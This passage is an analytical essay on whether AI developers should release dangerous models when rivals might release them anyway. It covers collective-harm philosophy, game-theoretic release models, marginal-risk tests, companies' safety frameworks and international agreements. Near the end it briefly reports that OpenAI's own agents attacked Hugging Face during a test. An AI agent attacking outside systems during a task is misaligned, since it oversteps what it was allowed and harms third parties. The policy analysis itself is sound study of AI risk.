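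Losses from fraud, like the stolen beans, can be too small for each victim to notice and still add up. If fraud committed with a new model costs each of 100 million people one extra cent a year, the total loss is $1 million a year. If a rival also releases a model, the fraud it enables adds to the total, and the first $1 million is still lost.

Increases in pain that are too small to notice raise a further difficulty. In Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, which the New Statesman retells, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the current to all of a thousand victims. By the end the victims are in agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, explains that one of Parfit's concerns was whether imperceptible harms are possible at all.

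The American philosopher Shelly Kagan denies that such cases are possible. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he uses a version with one victim and a thousand switches. Someone asks the victim after each switch is flipped whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some point, and the switch flipped just before it changes makes a difference he can feel. Since nobody knows which switch that will be, everyone who flips one risks causing more pain.

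Nefsky, who calls the general difficulty the "Problem of Collective Harm", challenged Kagan in a 2011 reply. It disputes his claim that every such case contains a point where a single act makes a morally relevant difference. Kagan's reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. It also proves less than he needs, because one noticeable step somewhere doesn't show that the average switch does a thousandth of the total harm. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons. On the other side, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that either many acts each make a small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

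This dispute matters less for most releases than for the case of the torturers. The harms from a release, such as lost money or infections, can usually be counted, so nobody has to decide whether a harm can exist if no one feels it.

### Chickens and T-shirts

Kagan also discusses harms that occur once enough people have acted. In one example, a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably make no difference, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the shop to order 25 more, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered. More generally, if n acts together trigger a harm B, Kagan gives each act a 1/n chance of triggering it, so the expected harm of each is B/n.

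Kagan then refines the example. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, even the fiftieth customer makes no difference, although that purchase triggers the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. A purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Kagan also accepts that if a shopper knew for certain that 66 others would buy, "there is no consequentialist objection" to being the sixty-seventh. So he doesn't reject the third premise, but he thinks people are hardly ever in a position to use it.

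Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough to see that 1/n is far too high. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would add one shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing sales past 18,000, and his sales record shows that the chance is far smaller. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains contain similar buffers, which can be small as long as they are reliable.

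For developers, the disagreement is over what they know about q, the chance that each rival releases. Kagan's method gives each of five developers a 1 in 5 chance of being pivotal, which is the right average for a developer that considers every value of q equally likely. If it knows that q is 0.9, the chance is 1 in 10,000, as Budolfson would expect. But better information can also make restraint look more valuable, since a developer that knows q is 0.05 has an 81% chance of being pivotal.

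The shop also differs from the threshold model because it has a new threshold after every 25 sales. In *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, Mösenbacher distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. Nobody can cross a singular threshold twice, so Kagan's argument is weaker for a second release than for a second crate of chickens. In a footnote, Mösenbacher mentions another possibility, that each person has a separate chance of triggering the harm whatever the others do. This is close to the independent-chance model, where a rival's release is a much weaker excuse for one's own.

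Norcross, who defends the same approach as Kagan, responds that critics have neither undermined the original calculations nor shown that significantly different ones would fail to justify giving up meat. He may be right about meat, but the T-shirt example shows that 1/n can't be taken for granted. Budolfson also raises an awkward consequence of judging acts only by the difference they make. Factory farms could make buying their meat harmless by behaving even worse, deliberately wasting more animals until no single purchase affected production. In the same way, a reckless developer that vows to publish everything gives all its rivals an excuse to release too.

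### A small chance against a private gain

Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore a chance just because it is tiny. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested US state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. But the result affects everyone in the US, then 200 million people. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is therefore twice the average benefit to one American, minus the burden of voting.

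Suppose that a developer would gain $50 million by publishing a model, and that the first release by any of five developers, including this one, would do $100 billion of damage. Suppose also that a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. If each of the four rivals independently has an 80% chance of releasing, the chance that none of them does is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The developer's release therefore does $160 million of expected harm, more than three times what the developer gains, so the developer should hold back even though somebody else will almost certainly publish.

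If each rival has a 90% chance of releasing, the probability of being pivotal falls to 0.01% and the expected harm falls to $10 million. The gain is five times the expected harm, so on these figures the developer should publish.

The answer changes when q is about 0.85, and few developers could estimate their rivals' intentions that precisely. This uncertainty favours restraint. A developer that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.9 should average the expected harms at those two values, which gives $85 million. Using q = 0.85 instead would give only about $51 million.

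The calculation also assumes that the rivals decide independently. If there is even a 1% chance that all four will hold back for a shared reason, such as an alarming test result, the expected harm is at least $1 billion. A developer that relies on the replaceability argument therefore needs to be very confident that its rivals won't all hold back together.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky is sceptical of using expected value to show that individuals make a difference, partly because of Budolfson's buffers. This is a good reason to be careful with the probabilities, but it doesn't justify treating a small probability as zero when the possible harm is this large.

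### Complicity, fairness and clean hands

Many people would still object to the release even if it were certain to make no difference. One reason is that someone who helps a wrongdoer is complicit in the wrong, even if the wrongdoer could have got the same help elsewhere. Budolfson agrees that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same otherwise. But he doubts that buying meat is complicity of this kind, because a purchase that doesn't affect production doesn't affect the farm's revenue either.

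If criminals use a developer's model, the developer is more closely connected to the harm than a shopper is, because it supplied the tool. But the developer doesn't attack anyone, and most people who download the model will do nothing wrong. The charge of complicity seems strongest when the developer had clear warning of a particular misuse and published the model anyway.

Kagan points out that even if a group has a duty, it is unclear whether each member inherits it, or what a member should do when it conflicts with their own duties. If four developers have already published, the fifth can't fulfill the group's duty to keep the technology private. According to *Reasons and Persons*, someone who has done the best they could alone should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they ought to have done so. A developer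 that says its rivals will publish anyway should therefore be able to say what it did to dissuade them.

Another objection is that release is unfair, since a developer that publishes while its rivals hold back takes a gain they gave up. Glover thinks unfairness matters when it makes things harder for others, as when one passenger refuses to help push a car, but not when someone skips a vote that their side will win anyway. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) replies that someone worried about fairness thinks unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone.

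A different reason for refusing is the wish to keep one's hands clean. Glover takes this idea from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie goes on to rule the world. Glover admires people like this but thinks the principle can be self-indulgent. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. If he refuses, he keeps his hands clean, but nineteen more people die. Similarly, a developer that won't publish a safer model, when publishing it would stop a rival from publishing a worse one, protects its conscience while other people are harmed.

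The usual reply to all these objections is that holding back doesn't lower the risk. If a rival publishes an equivalent model the next day, the same people can do the same damage, even if the developer that held back is blameless. This is true if the rivals take no notice of the refusal. But a developer that refuses on principle, whatever it expects of others, also gives its rivals one less competitor to worry about. In the release game with five developers, where the gain from releasing is half the loss, developers will hold back only if each thinks the chance that any given rival will release is below 16%. If one developer is known never to release, the limit for the other four rises to 21%. Glover similarly observes that Solzhenitsyn's refusal to go along had effects in Russia that were well worth the risk, even for someone who counts only consequences.

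## Release rules that depend on what others do

Under rules written by several of the largest AI companies, how strictly a company treats one of its own dangerous models depends partly on what its competitors have published. Governments have used the same idea, and most versions of it are based on a test of what a release adds.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open models, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add, assesses how hard that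 added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to show how much open models added to misuse risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration came to a similar view in a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models, and advised the government to monitor the risks. The report was not binding, and President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it in January 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

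The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for open models. It cites early studies finding that chatbots from 2023 did not significantly raise biosecurity risks above those of an internet search, but also several studies finding that open image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses the test less strongly, calling it "one approach" and noting how hard it is to estimate how a model will change risk after release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists.

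Marginal risk is defined in nearly the same way as the effect of restraint, except that it usually counts only what others have already released, not what they may release next. The definition makes sense whether or not harms add up. But nobody can observe the world both with and without a release, so developers compare test scores instead. If a new model can't do anything dangerous that public models can't already do, they conclude that it adds no risk. This shortcut assumes something close to the threshold model.

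Suppose the five developers with equally dangerous models release them one after another. A comparison of abilities would flag the first release and pass the other four. That is correct in the threshold version, because the first release does all the harm, but in the additive version the four releases that pass add 80 of the 100 units.

Adding up marginal risks can also understate the total risk. Suppose four released models each have an independent 50% chance of leading to disaster. The total risk is 93.75%, and without any one of the models it would be 87.5%, so each developer can correctly report a marginal risk of 6.25 percentage points. Those four figures add up to only 25 percentage points, far less than the total risk.

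### A baseline that moves

The result of the test depends on what counts as already possible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the second baseline rises with each release. The paper finds that developers don't consistently say which they use.

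Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest public model, and developers use the whole allowance every time. Ten releases then multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the risk starts at 100 units, the first release adds 10 units and the tenth adds about 24. A fixed allowance of 10 units per release would only double the risk over ten releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for a related reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

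The 2025 safety report calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. It proposes that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and objects to comparing a new frontier model with every other available model, because so many of those models lack adequate safeguards.

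A limit of 150 units would allow the first four increases of 10%, which take the risk to 146 units, but not the fifth, which would take it to 161. Defenders of the marginal test make the good objection that such a limit can block even models that add no risk. Suppose a developer beyond the regulator's reach publishes a model that takes the risk to 170 units. If the regulator then forbids every release until the total is back under 150, the public loses the benefits of the blocked models, and the risk stays at 170 because withholding them does not undo the earlier release.

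The reply justifies releasing a model that adds no risk, but not one that adds another 10%, which would take the risk from 170 to 187. A regulator could allow releases that add nothing and still refuse any increase while the total is over the limit. That compromise would be reasonable if anyone could measure the total. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so it is much easier to tell which of two models is more dangerous than to tell how dangerous either one is. This is probably a large part of why developers prefer to measure marginal risk.

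Developers also have to share a fixed limit. If the risk stands at 146 units and two developers each have a model that would add 3, only one can publish. Giving the remaining room to whoever asks first would reward haste, which a safety rule should not do. Better defences make more room for everyone. If faster patching reduced the harm from existing models by a third, a total of 170 would fall to 113.

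### What the companies' rules allow

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the safety frameworks of thirteen AI organizations and found that at least six compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. These are some of the main provisions, with a later one from Anthropic:

| Developer and date | What matters about others | What follows |
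|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the harm could happen without this particular model | The model counts as "critical" only if it could not |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on several conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has reached a capability level, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
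| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models are about as capable and less secure | Google DeepMind may relax its recommended security |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether a competitor is close behind | Anthropic no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. The condition about overall risk matters most. OpenAI can meet that condition if the rival's model already does all the harm, but if each model adds its own harm, an honest assessor would have to reject the change.

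The promise to stay more protective limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Suppose five companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and one of them drops to 3. If the other four have OpenAI's clause and think its conditions hold, each may go down to just above 3, so the least careful company still sets the standard for the whole industry. The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising the framework in August, after its model Astra came close to the critical capability level for cybersecurity.

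Anthropic's policy has loosened in stages. In 2023 it allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and only in consultation with the government. The October 2024 version replaced this with the broader clause in the table, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports the latest change, in version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers pauses in development as well as release.

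The condition about a lead makes sense in the threshold model when everybody knows the order in which developers will be ready, because then only the leader can delay the danger by pausing alone. But pausing uses up the lead, so if Anthropic is four months ahead, its duty to pause ends after four months. In the additive model, a pause by the company in second place reduces the total risk as much as a pause by the leader.

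Meta's rule comes closest to testing whether a model is pivotal. If two companies publish models that can each help a terrorist carry out the same attack, the attack would still be possible with only one of them, so neither model uniquely enables it and neither counts as critical. Parfit's two shooters could use the same reasoning to defend themselves. The rule works much better for the first company to develop a model with a given ability, provided the company doesn't treat rivals' unreleased models as already public.

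Google DeepMind's clause concerns how well a company protects its model weights from theft. The threshold model often describes this risk well. If several companies hold equally capable models, a thief needs only one copy and will target the company with the weakest security. Google DeepMind concludes that its recommendations will have limited value to society unless the entire field adopts them. The February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company removed that sentence in September.

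A developer can also loosen a rule without mentioning competitors. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of these documents, records that one developer used to promise not to release a model with a "high" risk. The later version allows it to deploy such a model once it has reduced the risk to a moderate level, a change it disclosed in its log. The new rule may be reasonable for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it depends on safeguards that users can't remove.

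### A policy written for open weights

Most of these frameworks deal mainly with models that a company keeps on its own machines. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has a policy written for publishing weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company decided to publish two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested the models itself, had four outside organizations test them, and retrained them to bring out their most harmful abilities. It concluded that the models probably would not add material risk beyond existing open models.

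The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ease of customization, its accessibility and its handling of images and sound would make harmful abilities easier to use. This improves on comparing top scores, which would miss people who start misusing models because a more convenient one is available. But the company still compares Inkling with other open models, so the baseline will rise as they improve.

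For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes stages, such as monitored access, retraining on the company's own computers and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough once defences improve. Better defences are a stronger reason to publish than a rival's release, because they reduce the harm.

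The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* instead bases a developer's duties on how its model compares with the best closed models. For a model that exceeds them, it calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. This rule is easy to apply, but it may be too lenient on models just below the closed frontier. Nobody can monitor an open model running on a private machine, so the first open model to match a closed one can add a great deal of risk.

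### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that restricted sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The rule did not cover published weights. It also used a moving baseline, exempting any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so more closed models would be exempt as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

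The exemption made sense because there is little point in stopping a company from sending a model to another country if anybody there can download a better one. But it meant that any developer in the world could relax American controls by publishing a stronger model. It also compared models only by overall power, so a closed model that was weaker overall but unusually good at biology would have been exempt.

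Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing companies to compare their models with open models when deciding how well to secure the weights. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safeguards against misuse.

### When matching a rival adds risk

To lower its safeguards without raising the total risk, a company has to know how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are and how the change would affect everyone else. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know any of these reliably. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it still hadn't determined whether its own model needed them. A company is likely to know even less about a rival's model, and it has a commercial reason to assume that a rival's safeguards are weak.

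Even if it gets all of this right, the risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals also know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both. A terrorist who has never heard of an obscure, dangerous model might use a famous one instead. Weakening the famous model's safeguards would then make an attack more likely, even though a better tool was already available. Two models with different strengths may also do more together than either does alone, so the second release could be the one that makes an attack possible.

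The risk of accidents is closer to additive. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a company's own users are no safer because a rival is careless. For loss of control over an AI system, Williams and colleagues give an example in which each model's risk is independent. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could roughly double the total chance. A company that copies a reckless rival because the risk supposedly already exists would then add almost as much risk as the rival did.

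They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport regulation does use a relative standard, but requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that emerging practices in AI safety may undermine established ways of managing risk.

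Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No mine could have prevented the cancer by taking precautions alone, yet some courts would hold every mine liable. A company would find it especially hard to claim that a harm was unforeseeable if it had guarded against the danger and then removed the safeguard because of a competitor.

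*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies a further problem with counting models that competitors are only expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to, so company policies would allow the bad equilibrium of the release game. A rule that counts only models already public is safer, because the first company to release can't use other companies' models as an excuse.

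### How many have to agree

A release rule that depends on what others do can also encourage restraint, if a developer promises to hold back as long as its rivals do. How many developers have to join depends on how the harms from their releases combine.

The economist Scott Barrett made this distinction central to his work on global public goods. *Why Cooperate?* (2007) contrasts eradicating smallpox with slowing climate change. Eradication had to succeed in every country, because the last one with the virus could reinfect the others, while climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions. Preventing a release that does all its harm the first time is like eradicating smallpox, so every capable developer has to hold back. In the additive model, an agreement among only some developers still helps, because each release they prevent reduces the total harm.

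Barrett's work on treaties suggests that agreements are not easier when harms add up. No authority can force a country to join a treaty, so each member has to be better off inside it than outside. In the additive game, a developer gains 5 by publishing, and every developer loses 2 from each release. Two developers that agree to act in their joint interest would still publish, because holding back one model avoids a combined loss of 4 but gives up a gain of 5. Three developers would avoid a combined loss of 6, so an agreement among three is worth keeping.

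Each of the three members then gets −4, because the other two developers publish. If one member left, the remaining pair would publish as well and everyone would get −5, so no member wants to leave. An outsider gets 1 by publishing while the three hold back but would get −2 as a fourth member, so neither outsider wants to join. The agreement therefore stops at three members, and the two developers that refused to join do better than those that did.

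Changing the cost of a release produces the discouraging result for which Barrett is best known:

| Cost of each release to every developer | Members of a stable agreement | What each would gain if all five held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 |

Fewer developers cooperate when there is more to gain from cooperation, because a small group then has enough reason to hold back releases even if the rest don't. All developers join only when there is little to gain.

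In the threshold game, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 10, universal restraint is an equilibrium, so if an agreement includes every capable actor, none of them gains by breaking it alone. The experiments with pledges also gave the best results under this rule when people knew exactly what they had to do.

Developers can avoid the risk of withholding a technology for nothing by agreeing that their promise binds nobody until everyone has signed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has a similar clause. It can't come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and by 2025 several still had not. Such a clause protects willing parties from being bound while others are not, but it also lets any required party block the agreement.

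If one developer gains more than it loses by publishing, the others can pay it not to publish. Suppose its gain is 12 instead of 5. A payment of slightly more than 2 would be enough, and the other four would be willing to pay up to 5 each, since they get 0 if nobody publishes and −5 if everybody does. But paying people not to publish dangerous models gives others a reason to build them.

### Tipping

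In cases between the threshold and additive models, a few actors can sometimes change everybody's behaviour. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Their main example is an airline deciding whether to pay for screening bags when its planes also carry bags transferred from other airlines. The 1988 Lockerbie bomb reached a Pan Am jet this way, in a suitcase from a connecting flight.

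Suppose an airline's own unscreened bags would destroy its plane with probability p, and unscreened bags from another airline would destroy it with probability q. If the loss is L, screening is worth pL when the other airline also screens, but only p(1 − q)L when it doesn't, because a plane can be destroyed only once. If the cost of screening is between these two amounts, either both airlines screen or neither does. This is the independent-chance model, with failing to screen in place of releasing a technology.

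Kunreuther and Heal show that when the actors differ, persuading one or a few of them can be enough to tip the rest. Suppose five developers each lose 10 in a disaster, and each release separately has a 50% chance of causing it. Their gains from publishing are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 4.5. If all five publish, the fifth release adds only 0.3 to a developer's expected loss, so nobody wants to stop. Now suppose a government or a public campaign persuades the developer with the largest gain to hold back. The others follow one by one:

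| Gain from publishing | Others still publishing | Expected loss from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |

Each loss is larger than the gain beside it, so each developer stops publishing, which gives the next one a reason to stop too. In the end, the developer that started the process also prefers to hold back, because it would now lose 5 and gain 4.5 by publishing.

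If one release were certain to cause the disaster, persuading one developer to stop would not start this process. The others would still face the full loss until only one was publishing, so four of the five developers would have to stop before the fifth had any reason to follow. If harms added up, nobody would respond, because each developer's gain and its share of the harm from its own release would stay the same. Other companies are therefore most likely to follow one company's example when each release has a substantial chance, but not a certainty, of causing disaster.

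### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the American industry argued about these questions in public. Nvidia and other companies signed a letter in favour of open weights, which had over 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both offer mostly closed models.

The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas". This is the replaceability argument applied to countries. If the United States restricts its developers, foreign ones will publish instead, and Americans will face the same danger with less benefit. As with companies, the argument is weaker when the American model would be better, cheaper or earlier than the foreign one.

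But the signatories don't offer to hold back if others do. They argue that openness may make AI safer, which would weaken the case for holding back at all, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible when a maker can recall its product, but published weights can't be recalled. Somebody may have to suffer the harm before the rule applies, and a restriction could then only prevent further releases.

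In Anthropic's separate statement, Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to exempt less capable ones. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

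In the threshold model Amodei is right, because a dangerous file released in any country is available in every country. In the additive model, testing in the United States alone would still remove part of the risk, so the lack of an agreement with China would be a poor reason to postpone it. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop companies from training models on the answers of closed models on an industrial scale. His main concern is military power and repression, but having fewer capable developers would also mean fewer parties to any agreement.

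Anthropic had used an argument from substitutes a month earlier. The Next Web reports that a US order in June restricted access to two of its models by nationality, and that Anthropic switched them off worldwide because it couldn't enforce the rule on a shared service. The company objected that the restricted capability was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web regards this as the same argument the open-weights letter makes. The two arguments share a premise, but the government could have extended its order to GPT-5.5, a closed model from another American company, and it can't do that with weights that people have already downloaded.

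Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition urging the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. This is close to what follows from the release game, since developers that would slow down together but not alone need a way to trust one another. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September OpenAI also argued that international standards could solve collective action problems, and that discussions of them should cover open as well as closed models.

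OpenAI has also held back releases without making this conditional on what its rivals do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it is pacing its releases and withholding models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. The kind of harm involved helps explain why acting alone makes sense. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a pause at OpenAI makes another such attack less likely whether or not other companies pause. The same pause does much less to stop criminals who could use someone else's model.

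### China's part in an agreement

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek series. American companies with closed models can delay when a new ability first exists, but developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek largely determine when everyone can download it. An agreement to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to include them.

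The rules that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 came mostly from Western developers. Shanghai AI Lab had published a safety framework, but Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. DeepSeek's researchers did acknowledge, in a 2025 *Nature* article about their R1 model, that sharing a model openly creates a risk of misuse, though they had already published R1's weights.

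The Chinese government has encouraged openness while recognizing some of its dangers. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports cross-border open-source communities. A safety framework issued that September under the country's internet regulator lists the misuse of open models as a risk. If Beijing sees open models mainly as a way to win influence and customers abroad, its companies may gain more from publishing than they expect to lose, and a promise of American restraint would not persuade them to stop.

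Amodei thinks limited cooperation may still be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Biological weapons are the most promising place to start. An engineered epidemic would not stop at a border, so every country could lose far more than its companies gain by publishing models. Governments have much less reason to restrain their own industries to prevent fraud against foreigners. A narrow agreement would also let developers keep publishing models that lack dangerous biological abilities, so countries would have to give up less to join.

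Even an agreement that included every capable developer would soon be incomplete. Open models trail closed ones by months, and training keeps getting cheaper, so more developers reach abilities that only a few had before. If five developers sign and two more become capable within a year, each with an independent 50% chance of publishing, the chance that nobody publishes falls to 25%, even if all five keep their word. The signatories would have to bring in each new developer before it was ready to publish, or use the delay to prepare for a release.
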